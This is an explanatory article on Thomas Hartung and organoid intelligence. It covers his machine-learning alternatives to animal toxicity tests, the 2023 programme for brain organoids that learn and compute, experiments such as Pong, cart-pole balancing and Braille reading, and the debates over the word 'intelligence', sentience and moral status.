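# Thomas Hartung on organoid intelligence and its ethical questions

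## Who is Thomas Hartung, and what does he mean by organoid intelligence?

Organoid intelligence (OI) is a research programme that aims to make lab-grown human brain tissue learn and compute. It uses brain organoids, which are small three-dimensional cultures of human brain cells that grow from stem cells and reproduce some features of the developing brain. Researchers already use organoids to study brain development and disease. OI would add electrodes, sensors and software so that the tissue can receive information, respond to it and change with practice.

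*Organoid intelligence (OI)* (Smirnova, Caffo and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name and set out the programme. Thomas Hartung, a toxicologist at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, is the paper's senior and corresponding author. His colleague Lena Smirnova is the first author, and all 21 authors claim to have coined the term together, so calling OI "Hartung's idea" is shorthand at best.

Hartung studied biochemistry, medicine and mathematics with informatics at German universities, according to Technology Networks' *Thomas Hartung, PhD*. From 2002 to 2008 (dates from Global Science Collaboration's conference profile, *Thomas Hartung*), he led ECVAM, the European Commission's centre for validating alternatives to animal tests, in Ispra, Italy. He then became director of the Center for Alternatives to Animal Testing (CAAT) at Johns Hopkins. His CV at the Lake Como School (2026) and his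 entry on Georgetown University's *Other Faculty* page both state that he still runs CAAT and its sister centre at the University of Konstanz, and that he holds the Doerenkamp-Zbinden Chair for Evidence-based Toxicology. The CV also lists a link to the Johns Hopkins Data Science and AI Institute and his role as founding editor of the journal *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*. He came to brain organoids after two decades of looking for ways to test chemicals without animals, and had earlier used machine learning for that purpose.

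### Replacing animal tests with software

Hartung's case against animal tests relies heavily on evidence that their results are hard to reproduce. REACH, the European Union's chemicals law, requires companies to register their substances, and the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) publishes summaries of the safety studies. Hartung's group downloaded these in December 2014 and used text-processing software to build a database of about 10,000 chemicals and 800,000 studies. Laboratories had tested many substances repeatedly. They had run the Draize test, in which technicians put a substance into rabbits' eyes, more than 90 times on each of two chemicals.

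The wasteful repeats do show how often a test gives the same result twice. *Predicting toxicity of chemicals* (Hartung, 2019) reports the figures for six common tests that use 55% of the animals in European toxicology. Of the substances that were toxic in the first test, only 69% were toxic in a repeat (the test's sensitivity). Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity (the share of harmless substances that a test correctly clears), was 81%. Results also differ between species. Tests in mice and guinea pigs gave the same result for skin allergens 77% of the time, and tests in mice and rats gave the same result for cancer in just 53% of cases. Hartung concludes that nobody should expect an alternative to match a single animal result more closely than a second animal test would.

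The alternative he favoured was read-across, predicting a chemical's hazards from test data on chemicals of similar structure. Toxicologists did this by hand, one substance at a time, with an expert arguing that two molecules were similar enough. Luechtefeld, Marsh and colleagues, with Hartung as senior author, automated it in *Machine Learning of Toxicological Big Data Enables Read-Across Structure Activity Relationships (RASAR)* (2018).

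The software first turns each molecule into a fingerprint of 881 yes-or-no features, which describe its atoms, rings and other structural parts. The similarity of two molecules is the number of features they share, divided by the number that at least one of them has:

S(a, b) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one molecule has 40 of the features, another has 50, and they share 30, their similarity is 30/60, or 0.5. For a new chemical, the simple version of RASAR uses its similarity to the nearest chemical known to be toxic and to the nearest one known to be harmless. A logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, converts these two numbers into a probability of hazard. If the probability falls in an intermediate range, the software makes no prediction, which was the case for about 18% of chemicals. Sensitivity was around 80%, but specificity was mostly between 50% and 70%.

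A second version, the Data Fusion RASAR, also uses data on other properties. For each of 74 properties, it takes the chemical's own value, if known, and its similarity to the nearest positive and nearest negative neighbours. The resulting 222 numbers per chemical are used to train a random forest, a model that pools the votes of many decision trees. The extra data help when direct evidence is missing. For instance, a chemical may have no close neighbour with an eye test but several with skin tests, and skin corrosion proved a strong predictor of eye irritation. The database held 833,844 property values for 80,908 chemicals. For each hazard, the researchers trained the model on 80% of the chemicals and predicted the other 20%, then repeated this with different splits until they had predicted every chemical.

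| Hazard | Repeat animal test: sensitivity / specificity | Data Fusion RASAR: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Acute oral toxicity | 87% / 97% | 94% / 86% |
| Acute toxicity through the skin | 65% / 91% | 89% / 94% |
| Skin irritation or corrosion | 68% / 83% | 98% / 75% |
| Eye irritation | 75% / 92% | 99% / 70% |
| Skin allergy (guinea pig test) | 70% / 95% | 80% / 96% |

Averaged over nine hazards, the software reached 87% balanced accuracy, against 81% for the repeat animal tests. The table supports a narrower claim than the subtitle of Hartung's 2019 article, "software beats animal testing". Most of the gain is in sensitivity, and the trade-off for eye irritation was that the model wrongly flagged 30% of the harmless chemicals. Its balanced accuracy there was 84%, almost the same as the rabbit test's 83.5%. For acute oral toxicity, the animal test scored slightly higher, 92%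 to 90%.

A more awkward problem is that Luechtefeld and colleagues scored the animal tests against a second animal test, but scored the software against official hazard classifications. Those classifications draw on animal studies, expert judgement and earlier read-across, so the software was partly predicting the results of the method it is based on. Hartung wrote that any score above the animal tests' reproducibility means either overfitting or reference data that hold more information than a single test. Luechtefeld and colleagues favour the second explanation, which is plausible, but it also means that the 87% and the 81% measure different things. They also computed the similarity features from the whole database before setting any chemicals aside, so the held-out chemicals were not entirely new to the model.

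In 2019, Alves and colleagues published a comment in the same journal, *Toxicological Sciences*, questioning the quality of the data and whether the work met accepted standards for models that predict toxicity from chemical structure. Luechtefeld, Marsh and Hartung replied that the critics had missed the difference between a big-data method and traditional models, which learn one property from a small, carefully curated dataset. The reply is somewhat persuasive, since a wrong entry matters less when many neighbours inform a prediction. Outsiders still needed to check the entries, but this was hard because ECHA forbids republication of its data, so the group could share the database only with collaborators.

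Regulators were cautious from the start. Mike Rasenberg, ECHA's head of computational assessment, called the paper a good initiative but told *Nature* that "we can't yet do all toxicology with a computer" (quoted in the Food Packaging Forum's *Computational method outperforms animal tests*). Some of the method's developers later reported in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) that new Australian chemicals legislation includes the method. As of 2026, read-across is an established part of European regulation, but the frameworks require a documented and biologically reasoned case. Hartung and Rovida (2025), in *Mechanistic read-across comes of age*, single out ECHA's assessment framework and the European Food Safety Authority's 2025 guidance.

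### Why a toxicologist grows brain tissue

RASAR works where decades of animal data exist. None of the nine hazards it covers concerns the brain, and damage to a developing brain is among the harms toxicologists find hardest to test for. CAAT has a programme on this kind of damage, called developmental neurotoxicity, and its researchers wanted living human tissue to study it.

Two techniques made that possible. Researchers first reprogram adult cells, typically from skin, into induced pluripotent stem cells (iPSCs), which can become almost any cell type. They then steer the iPSCs towards becoming brain cells and let them organise themselves in three dimensions instead of spreading flat across a dish. In the Johns Hopkins cultures, neurons are present after four weeks, and glia, the cells that support and insulate neurons, emerge at about eight. Roughly 40% of the nerve fibres acquire myelin,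 the fatty sheath that speeds up signals, which is close to the 50% in a human brain. The cells fire spontaneously and react to electrical stimulation.

These organoids each measure less than 0.5 mm across and contain fewer than 100,000 cells. Smirnova and colleagues put them at roughly one three-millionth the size of the human brain. Other laboratories have grown organoids of 3 to 5 mm and kept them alive for more than a year. The Johns Hopkins group aimed instead for large numbers of standardised organoids, which makes sense for toxicology, where a difference between two cultures should come from the chemical being tested. Organoids lack the brain's regional layout, and most have no blood vessels.

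Organoids appeal to researchers in toxicology and medicine because the tissue is human. Smirnova and colleagues blame the poor record of Alzheimer's drug trials partly on animal models that reproduce only some aspects of the disease. They also want to know whether drugs and pollutants impair cognitive development. A chemical could damage cells' ability to learn while leaving them alive and normal in appearance, and an ordinary organoid that never learns anything cannot reveal that damage. Toxicologists therefore have a reason to want organoids that learn, even if they never compute anything useful.

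Hartung has a financial interest too. He is an inventor on a Johns Hopkins patent for producing brain organoids. AxoSim, a New Orleans company, licenses the patent, and Hartung receives a share of the royalties and consults for the company. Smirnova also consults for AxoSim, and both declare these interests in the paper.

### The 2022 workshop and the Baltimore Declaration

*First Organoid Intelligence (OI) workshop to form an OI community* (Morales Pantoja, Smirnova and colleagues, 2023) describes the workshop Johns Hopkins held online from 22 to 24 February 2022. Hartung told the participants that his team had been developing the idea for two years, working on ethics, organoids, electrophysiology and data processing. He cited two precedents, both using flat cell cultures. Steve Potter's group at Georgia Tech had used rat neurons to control a robot in 2001, and the Australian company Cortical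 Labs had trained neurons to play the video game Pong. Hartung asked, "Can we grow the next supercomputer in a lab?" and then discussed how learning in a dish might help research on dementia and impaired brain development.

The participants had received an early draft of the OI paper before the workshop, so the idea did not originate there, though the authors credit the discussions with shaping the final text. The workshop's purpose, stated in its title, was to form a community. The publisher Frontiers helped to pay for the meeting, and its chief executive editor, Fred Fenter, opened the proceedings and presented the paper as an inaugural article for a new flagship journal. The paper, the workshop report and the Declaration all appeared in Frontiers journals on 28 February 2023. The paper was peer reviewed, with the neuroscientist Karl Friston as one of two reviewers, but this was a planned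 launch, and the Declaration's language ("world-changing", "game-changing") reflects that.

Hartung, Smirnova and Itzy Morales Pantoja, also of CAAT, drafted *The Baltimore declaration toward the exploration of organoid intelligence* (2023), which has 43 signatories. Most are biologists, engineers and data scientists, many of them at Johns Hopkins. Others include the bioethicist J. Lomax Boyd, the philosopher Frederic Gilbert, two AxoSim employees and Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs. The signatories call on scientists everywhere to explore brain organoids, both to understand the brain and to develop new forms of biocomputing (computing with biological material). They say this will require tissue that better reproduces the brain's architecture, interfaces that carry signals in and out, and software to interpret the results.

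The signatories ask researchers to stay alert to any possibility that organoids develop "forms or aspects of consciousness", and to "mitigate and safeguard against this". They also want protection for cell donors and continuing discussion that considers the public's values until there is an accepted ethical framework. The Declaration does not provide that framework, and it names no type of experiment that researchers should avoid and no measurement that should make them stop. The paper goes further with a plan to bring ethicists into the research teams.

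### The proposed system

Smirnova and colleagues contrast organoid intelligence (OI) with artificial intelligence (AI). AI research tries to make computers more like brains, while OI research would try to make a culture of brain cells more like a computer. They expect such a system to need far less energy and training data than AI does. They concede that words like "intelligence" and "cognition" do not apply directly to simple cell cultures, and say they use them for the basic functions that underlie these abilities.

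The design starts with a bigger organoid, with a target of about 10 million cells, at least a hundred times today's number. The authors give as much attention to which cells and genes are present as to the cell count. They want more glia, which help to prune and adjust connections. They also want neurons that switch on immediate early genes, which become active as memories form. Only a fraction of neurons do this at once in brain regions that store memories, so the target is for 10 to 30% of the organoid's neurons to do it in response to an input. If all of them responded together, as may happen in a seizure, the tissue could not use different groups of cells to store different things.

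The lack of blood vessels limits how large an organoid can grow. Oxygen and nutrients must seep in from the surrounding liquid, and cells deeper than about 0.3 mm starve. An organoid less than 0.5 mm wide survives because no part of it is deeper than 0.25 mm. With a hundred times more cells at the same density, it would be about 4.6 times as wide, or somewhat over 2 mm, and its centre would be more than 1 mm from the liquid. The proposed remedy is microfluidics, which uses networks of fine channels to carry nutrients in and waste out. The channels could also deliver chemical signals to chosen spots.

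Researchers usually stimulate nerve cells and record their activity with a microelectrode array (MEA), a set of tiny electrodes. Most MEAs are flat, rigid chips, which make little contact with a spherical organoid. The group therefore designed a soft shell that folds itself around the organoid, with electrodes on its inner surface, an idea taken from the caps that doctors use to record brain waves from the scalp. A prototype shown in the paper encloses an organoid about 0.5 mm wide and records from three channels. That is enough to show that the shell works, but very few for reading a computation out of tens of thousands of cells.

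Researchers would send patterns of electrical pulses into the tissue through the shell, while the channels would supply neurotransmitters such as glutamate and dopamine. Later versions would take their input from cameras or other sensors, or from a second organoid made of retinal cells.

Neuroscientists understand less about writing signals into nerve tissue than about reading them out, but recording has limits too. A shell records only from the surface, so the authors consider adding Neuropixels, needle-like silicon probes developed for mice and rats. They estimate that one probe in an organoid 1 mm wide could record from 384 sites at a time and would be in range of about 14% of the cells, while displacing 1.5% of the tissue. But most neurons are silent most of the time, and even the best probes pick up fewer than 1% of those near them.

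Machine learning would then decode the recordings. The algorithms would have to separate signal from noise, measure how the organoid's activity and structure change after an input, and work out which changes correspond to which outputs. The recordings would produce so much data that the authors propose copying the particle physicists at CERN, who keep only the events that might matter and discard the rest as they arrive.

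The last step, feedback, would turn a recording set-up into a learning system. In an open loop, researchers stimulate the tissue and measure its response. In a closed loop, the response also affects what stimulation comes next, for example by moving a paddle in a game whose result is fed back to the tissue. Smirnova and colleagues define learning modestly, as a growing tendency to produce and retain a particular response to a given pattern of stimulation. They also point out that they can't use backpropagation, the standard way of training an artificial neural network. It calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and corrects it, but nobody can reset the synapses of living tissue one by one. The tissue has to rewire itself, and the experimenter can only choose what feedback it gets. Neuroscientists have several rival theories about which feedback would work, and Smirnova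 and colleagues present OI partly as a way to test them. When they published the design in 2023, they knew of no relevant study that had used brain organoids as a learning system.

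## Could brain organoids compute better than silicon-based AI?

No experiment has yet shown a brain organoid doing a useful computation better than ordinary software. The hope that one might rests on a comparison with the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts and often learns from a handful of examples. Smirnova and colleagues quantified that comparison in 2023.

### The energy and data arithmetic

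Frontier, then the world's most powerful supercomputer, draws 21 megawatts and performs about 10^18 calculations a second. Smirnova and colleagues cite an estimate that the brain works at a similar speed on 20 watts, which gives the brain an advantage in power of

21,000,000 W / 20 W ≈ 10^6

Their second comparison concerns data. People learn to judge whether two things are the same or different from about 10 examples, and honeybees need about 100. Machine-learning systems still failed at this after 10^6 examples in 2011 and 10^7 in 2018, so the human advantage is at least 10^7 / 10, or 10^6 again. (The human's ten examples come after years of looking at things, while the machine started from nothing.)

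If a person and a machine spend the same time on each example, the two advantages multiply to at least 10^12. Yet the paper gives the machine's extra energy use as 10^10, without showing the calculation. That figure does follow from two other numbers in the same passage, a typical machine-learning cluster at 10^6 watts and a whole human body at 100 watts:

(10^6 W / 10^2 W) × 10^6 = 10^10

The bigger problem is the assumption of equal time, because computers process examples far faster than people do. In the paper's own example, AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at the board game Go, trained on 160,000 games. A person playing five hours a day would need more than 175 years to play that many, but the training took four weeks on 50 graphics processors. It used about 4×10^10 joules, roughly what an active adult's body uses in a decade.

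If a Go professional needs ten years to reach the top, the player's brain uses about 6×10^9 joules in that time, and AlphaGo needed around six times as much. Counting only five hours of practice a day raises the ratio to about 30, still far below ten billion. AlphaGo's makers could also copy the finished program to other machines, but nobody can copy the synapses of a trained brain or organoid.

All these figures describe whole adult brains. In proportion to its size, a Johns Hopkins organoid would draw about seven millionths of a watt, but the incubator, pumps and recording computer around it need vastly more. Smirnova and colleagues acknowledge that the power demands of OI would differ greatly from those of a human body, given the energy that cell culture requires, and describe the comparisons as illustrations of the brain's efficiency.

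Press coverage has not always kept that caution. Agarwal (2025) wrote in the *National Geographic* article *Scientists want to build 'living' computers* that data from Johns Hopkins suggest biocomputing could cut AI's energy consumption by "1 million to 10 billion times". That range matches the 10^6 and 10^10 in the 2023 paper, which is probably the source, though the article names no study. If so, an illustration about brains has become a forecast about machines that nobody has built. The article's own example suggests a smaller gap. Training the language model GPT-3 took just under 1,300 megawatt-hours, about 370 times what one brain uses in 20 years.

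### How the claims about AI have aged

Smirnova and colleagues also argued that energy use kept AI from matching people at complex tasks such as driving, and that large companies were starting to reach the limits of machine learning. As of late 2026, driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, and AI systems have proved mathematical conjectures that specialists had failed to prove for decades.

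AI has also become much cheaper to run. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. Unless the provider is selling at a loss, the cost puts a rough upper limit on the energy used. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 0.04 cents buys 14,400 joules, which a human brain uses in 12 minutes. A scientist could spend longer than that on one hard question. This comparison leaves out the energy used to train the model and to educate the scientist.

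The authors' concern about total power demand has held up better. They took 1 megawatt as typical for an advanced machine-learning cluster. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the largest AI data center in operation has 946 megawatts of computing equipment. Today's models also still train on far more data than any person sees. If living tissue has an advantage, it is most likely in learning from little data.

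### Flat cultures and Pong

The best-known evidence comes from Cortical Labs, which used flat layers of neurons rather than organoids. In *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022), Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues grew human or mouse neurons on a dense microelectrode array and connected them to a simplified version of Pong. Their use of "sentience" started a separate dispute. Eight electrodes signaled the ball's position to the cells. The choice of electrode gave its height, and the pulse rate, from 4 to 40 a second, gave its distance. Activity in other regions of the culture moved the paddle up or down.

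The feedback is based on co-author Karl Friston's theory that nerve cells act to make their input more predictable. After a hit, all eight electrodes delivered the same brief, regular pulse. After a miss, the cells received four seconds of random stimulation, and then the ball set off in a random direction.

The team ran 399 sessions of 20 minutes and compared the first five minutes with the rest. The controls were dishes without cells, living cultures that moved the paddle without information about the ball, and a simulated paddle driven by random noise. Only the cultures that received the game's signals improved, and by the end they had longer average rallies than every control group. The human cultures started out worse than the empty dishes, which makes their gain look larger.

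Kagan and colleagues tested the feedback in a further 486 sessions. In one group, they replaced the stimulation after hits and misses with silence, and in another they let the ball bounce on after a miss. Only the group with the original feedback improved over a session, which is good evidence that the feedback caused the change. The improvement also counts as learning in a modest sense, since the paddle followed a preset rule and the gains could not have come from a trained decoder. But the skill was slight. The researchers counted any rally of more than three hits as long, and results did not improve from one day to the next.

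In *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, a later study from Cortical Labs, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025) compared these cultures with three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error. A culture played about 69 rallies in a session, so the researchers gave each algorithm 70 to train on. The cultures did better under that limit. This is the most direct support for the claim of data efficiency, but few engineers would face such a limit, because computers can run games very quickly and people normally train these algorithms on far more of them.

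### Do organoids learn?

Hartung's own group has worked on the more basic question of whether organoids have the machinery that learning requires. In the 2025 paper *Human neural organoid microphysiological systems show the building blocks*, Alam El Din, Moenkemoeller and colleagues, including Hartung and senior author Smirnova, followed human organoids for up to 14 weeks. The organoids formed synapses and made the receptors that strengthen or weaken them. Most of the memory-related immediate early genes the team measured became more active as the tissue matured.

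Drugs changed the activity in the expected directions. A drug that excites neurons raised the activity of two of these genes, and blocking NMDA receptors alone stopped the network's bursts of firing. The older organoids also came closer to "criticality", a state between order and chaos in which networks are thought to process information best.

In the last test, the researchers gave 14-week-old organoids four rounds of theta-burst stimulation, a pattern of rapid pulses that neuroscientists use to change the strength of synapses. They aimed it at one neuron in each well and reported both short- and long-term strengthening and weakening. The organoids had no task and received no feedback. The study therefore does not show learning in the sense of improving at a task, and the phrase "building blocks" in its title is accurate.

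In a December 2024 preprint, *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz, used mouse organoids to balance a virtual pole on a moving cart. They first stimulated individual neurons to find out which ones influenced which. They then chose two neurons to receive the pole's angle, coded as pulse rates, and two whose firing pushed the cart. An attempt ended when the pole tilted more than 16 degrees.

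The team trained the neurons only between attempts, and only when recent results had worsened. A reinforcement-learning program then picked a pair of other neurons to stimulate, favouring pairs whose stimulation had preceded improvement. For comparison, the team also stimulated random neurons, or none. These controls mattered because other researchers had reported that a hydrogel, a water-filled polymer with no cells, appeared to learn Pong. The team called a 15-minute cycle proficient if its better attempts lasted longer than 20.5 seconds, a threshold based on the top 1% of results from the best random controller they simulated.

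Across 16 organoids and 38 experiments, 2.3% of cycles were proficient without training, 4.4% with random training and 22.8% when the program chose the training. In separate runs where the program chose all the training, the share was 45.4%. *Cell Reports* published the work in 2026, and UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026) reports the headline result as 46%, against 4.5% for random training. Judging by the preprint, that compares the separate runs with random training from the first set of experiments, and comparing 22.8% with 4.4% is fairer. The difference is still large, but the statistics probably overstate its certainty, because the team treated cycles as independent, although many came from the same organoid and performance drifted over hours.

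The organoid controlled the cart, but with help from people and software. Researchers chose its input and output neurons, and chose again if no attempt in the first cycle lasted more than 10 seconds. Software tracked which stimulation worked. After a 45-minute rest, performance returned to its starting level. A few lines of conventional code can balance such a pole indefinitely. David Haussler, one of the team's leaders, told UC Santa Cruz that the goal is to advance brain research and treat neurological disease. He said that replacing computers with brain tissue would raise serious ethical issues, especially with human organoids.

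### Reading Braille

The Braille experiment has the most impressive-sounding result, but it also relies the most on conventional software. Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2025), in *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids*, used human organoids that the Swiss company FinalSpark rents out over the internet. A robot arm slid a touch sensor over the 26 Braille letters to make 1,300 recordings. Software turned each recording into pulses on eight electrodes and counted the organoid's spikes at each electrode for half a second. A support vector machine, a standard classification algorithm, then used the eight counts to identify the letter.

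Single organoids gave 57 to 67% accuracy, where guessing would give 3.85%. Combining three organoids raised it to 83%. But Liu and colleagues also ran the crucial control. They gave the same algorithm the pulse pattern directly, with no organoid involved, and it scored 82%. So one organoid lost information that was already in the pulses, and three organoids roughly restored it. They then tested both set-ups with corrupted data:

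| Corruption | Pulse pattern, no organoid | Three organoids |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 83% |
| Gaussian noise | 55% | 83% |
| Uniform noise | 67% | 82% |
| Missing values | 59% | 72% |
| Outliers | 65% | 68% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the organoids make the system more robust. The design supports a weaker conclusion, because they added the noise to the spike counts after the organoids had responded, so the tissue never had to process a noisy signal. The algorithm had 24 counts from three responses to the same letter, so it could rely on the undamaged ones. That may also help explain why three organoids did better than one, which scientists aren't sure about, according to the publisher's news item *Mini brain organoids ‘reading’ Braille marks key step towards biohybrid computing* (2026). Recording one organoid's response to each letter three times would be a useful further control.

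The set-up was an open loop in which only the algorithm learned, not the organoid. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*, the version published in October 2026, states that the experiment is not a direct test of organoid learning.

Another recent result suggests that organoids could be difficult to train over long periods, because they may respond less the more often they are stimulated. Nadimi, Gogineni and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus-Evoked Network Dynamics in Human Cortical Organoids*, found that stimulation set off a burst across the whole network almost at once, with no measurable spread from one place to another. Two organoids that had already been through several daily sessions responded on only about 10% of the electrodes by day seven. A third of the same age, stimulated for the first time that day, responded on about 93%. The study used only three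 organoids, and the researchers stimulated a whole line of electrodes with strong pulses, which may favour such bursts.

### The dispute over the word "intelligence"

Given results like these, some organoid researchers think the name does more harm than good. In November 2025 several of them told STAT, an American health news site, that it could cause a backlash. Sergiu Pașca, a Stanford neuroscientist who works with brain organoids, has criticised the claims of companies, which already have products to sell. According to Agarwal, FinalSpark charges $1,000 a month for remote access to its organoids, and Cortical Labs sells its biological computers for $35,000 each.

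In *Assessing the Utility of Organoid Intelligence*, an opinion article in the journal *Organoids*, Nestor and Wilson (2025) argue for dropping the term "organoid intelligence". Michael Nestor is chief scientific officer of Autica Bio, a company that does organoid research, and Richard Wilson is a philosopher. They argue that organoids have only 100,000 to 200,000 neurons, compared with the brain's 86 billion, and that their wiring is disorganised and they have no body or senses to give their activity a purpose. They consider it a category mistake to call that activity intelligent, using the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's term for putting a thing in the wrong class. They also fear a repeat of the 1990s enthusiasm for "neuroplasticity", which led to inflated claims for brain-training programs. They warn that exaggeration could bring in money at first but later lead to public distrust and needless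 regulation.

Their argument against scaling is less convincing. They invoke Eroom's law, the observation that the cost of developing a new drug has doubled about every nine years, to warn that biological systems don't improve as predictably as chips. But drug costs depend heavily on clinical trials and competition from existing medicines, so they are little evidence of whether a larger organoid would compute better. A better reason for doubt is that no two organoids behave alike, whereas an engineer can expect two chips of the same model to do so.

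Nestor and Wilson also direct much of their criticism at claims of sentience, but this criticism is partly misplaced because Smirnova and colleagues had already conceded that such words do not literally apply. Smirnova has responded to such worries by saying that the researchers are not trying to create a mind in a dish. She also told Agarwal that cellular computers are not close to the reliability or scale that mainstream computing needs, and that her team will keep using organoids to study and treat neurological conditions for the foreseeable future. The group's recent work fits that description. In *Towards learning and memory risk assessment with human brain organoids* (2026), Mohapatra, Alam El Din and colleagues, including Hartung, return to the toxicologist's problem of finding out what damages learning and memory.

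These replies answer the charge that the researchers misunderstand their own tissue, but not fully the complaint about the name. When a programme launches with the word "intelligence" and the promise of a new kind of computer, readers are likely to take both literally, even if the text qualifies them later.

### Hartung's forecast in 2026

Hartung now sounds more cautious about computing. In an interview for Simon Spichak's news article *Biocomputing* (May 2026), he said that a biocomputer that learns might need several years of training, much as people do, which would limit its applications. He thinks the research could help engineers design neuromorphic hardware, electronic chips that imitate the brain more closely. He also said that cloud access lets scientists get to know the systems, but that systematic experiments still need to happen in person.

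This is far from the faster decisions and greater data efficiency expected in the 2023 paper. Training for several years would also outlast most of today's cultures. Liu and colleagues report that FinalSpark's organoids stay active for up to about 100 days in good conditions. Cortical Labs' machines keep cells alive for up to six months. Each new organoid would have to start its training from the beginning.

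Fred Jordan, co-founder of FinalSpark, and Brett Kagan, chief scientific officer of Cortical Labs, are more hopeful, though both of their companies sell biocomputers. Kagan told Spichak that a graduate student had programmed the Cortical Labs system to play the shooting game *Doom* during a hackathon earlier in the year, and that people with little experience can build such things in 7 to 10 days. Jordan agrees with Hartung that training is the main obstacle, but expects researchers to overcome it. He predicted that in ten years biocomputers "will be way more useful than quantum computers today", a forecast that doesn't compare them with the silicon chips that run AI.

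## Could a brain organoid be sentient or have moral status?

Few researchers believe that today's brain organoids feel anything, and Hartung and his co-authors don't either. But OI would make organoids larger, train them and connect them to sensors, and each step would weaken a reason for thinking they feel nothing.

An entity has moral status if its interests count for their own sake. It is conscious if it has subjective experience. In ethics, sentience usually means the capacity for felt experience such as pain, and many philosophers think this capacity is enough for moral status. Hartung's papers also use "sentience" in a much weaker sense, which makes their position harder to determine.

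### The position in 2023

Smirnova and colleagues ask whether organoids could experience pain and, if so, whether they would suffer. They leave the question open because scientists do not agree on what consciousness requires. They distinguish consciousness from sentience, which they define as "awareness to stimuli", or response to sensory input. Awareness and response are different, since a smoke alarm responds to smoke without being aware of it. Smirnova and colleagues accept that their usage is debatable and say OI researchers still have to settle their terms.

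They add that the programme does not aim to recreate human consciousness, only functions related to learning, cognition and computing. This is a statement of intent, and human consciousness is a high standard for moral status. A mouse doesn't have it, yet most people think it is wrong to hurt one for no reason. They seem to recognise this, because they grant that sufficient advances in OI will raise questions about the moral status and welfare of organoids.

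For now, they point to size. At 12 weeks of development, a human fetus has a brain of about 3 grams, with roughly 3×10^9 cells in the developing cortex. A Johns Hopkins organoid has fewer than 10^5 cells in total, so the fetal cortex has at least

3×10^9 / 10^5 = 30,000

times as many. With the 10 million cells that the OI programme is aiming for, the ratio would fall to 300. Some laboratories already grow much larger organoids. Wood, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, describe organoids with tens of millions of neurons, which is more than a cockroach has but far fewer than an adult mouse.

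Size is only part of the comparison. Growth factors speed up an organoid's development, and Smirnova and colleagues report that after 10 weeks it shows some features, such as myelin, that first appear in a fetus after 20 weeks. They also expect that training and longer culture could increase its cognitive capabilities. Honeybees can learn the same-or-different task with only about a million neurons each, but their brains have an organisation that the organoid lacks and that a cell count doesn't measure.

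### The Greely dilemma

Smirnova and colleagues expect OI researchers to face the "Greely dilemma", named after Stanford law professor Henry Greely. Scientists build models of the human brain because many experiments on living people would be unethical. A model that is more like a human brain may teach them more, but it is also more likely to share the features that make those experiments wrong.

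In August 2019, a group led by Alysson Muotri, who later co-authored the OI paper, reported that human brain organoids had produced coordinated waves of electrical activity resembling those of premature babies. According to Scientific American's *Can Lab-Grown Brains Become Conscious?*, the waves continued for months before the team ended the experiment. The resemblance made the organoids more interesting as models of development, but also led ethicists to ask whether researchers should let organoids develop that far. The resemblance isn't strong evidence of consciousness, because very different networks can produce similar waves.

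Toxicologists may be able to use organoids that learn without feeling anything, because the kind of learning they want to study might not require experience. But nobody knows how to verify that an organoid feels nothing. Sentience would be harder to avoid in research on chronic pain or depression, because a complete model of either condition would include the suffering.

### Hartung's account of moral status

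*Brain organoids and organoid intelligence* (Hartung, Morales Pantoja and Smirnova, 2024) discusses moral status at greater length. Hartung conceived the article and wrote the first draft, which the other two reviewed and edited, so the article is better evidence of his own views than the 21-author paper of 2023.

The article states that organoids "clearly lack capacities for consciousness or cognition currently". Its main reason is that most theories of consciousness emphasise integration across the whole brain, which organoids don't have. Elsewhere the article is less certain, calling consciousness in present organoids unlikely and the extent of their sentience unsettled. The weaker wording is easier to defend, since the article also says there is no consensus on the criteria for consciousness.

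They argue that human neurons alone do not confer moral status and that counting neurons cannot settle the question. In their view, moral status depends on functional capacities such as sentience, so the answer could change as organoids develop. This view is reasonable, and it means that the comparison with a fetal brain offers limited reassurance, since size alone would neither exempt an organoid from concern nor entitle it to protection.

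The authors treat intelligence as a separate question, and note that a lack of it does not mean animals should go unprotected. They propose judging whether an organoid is intelligent by mapping cause and effect inside it. Researchers would look for chains in which the tissue turns an input into an intermediate representation and then into behaviour, and for loops that could support memory. Such a map would help check claims about learning, but it would not show whether the organoid feels anything.

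The article says the Pong experiment found that the neurons "can learn and exhibit sentience". Elsewhere, it says that moral status depends on capacities such as sentience. Together, the two statements imply that a flat layer of neurons playing Pong has a claim to moral status, which the authors surely do not believe.

No single meaning of "sentient" makes both the statement about Pong and the account of moral status plausible. The 2023 definition would make the statement about Pong true, because the cells did respond to input. But it would make the account of moral status implausible, since bacteria respond to sugar and automatic doors respond to people. With the ethical definition, the account of moral status makes sense, but nobody has shown that the Pong cultures are sentient.

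### The dispute over the Pong cultures

The phrase "exhibit sentience" comes from the title of Kagan and colleagues' 2022 paper. They defined sentience as being responsive to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. Their definition is narrower than the one in the OI paper, which Kagan co-authored. It excludes the smoke alarm, which never adapts, but little else. The cell-free hydrogel that appeared to learn Pong would also count as sentient if internal changes caused its improvement.

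In 2023 the neuroscientist Fuat Balcı and many colleagues published *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* in *Neuron*, which had published the original paper. They argued that the experiment did not justify the terms "intelligence" or "sentience". Kagan and colleagues replied in the same issue with *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, defending their use of the terms as they had defined them.

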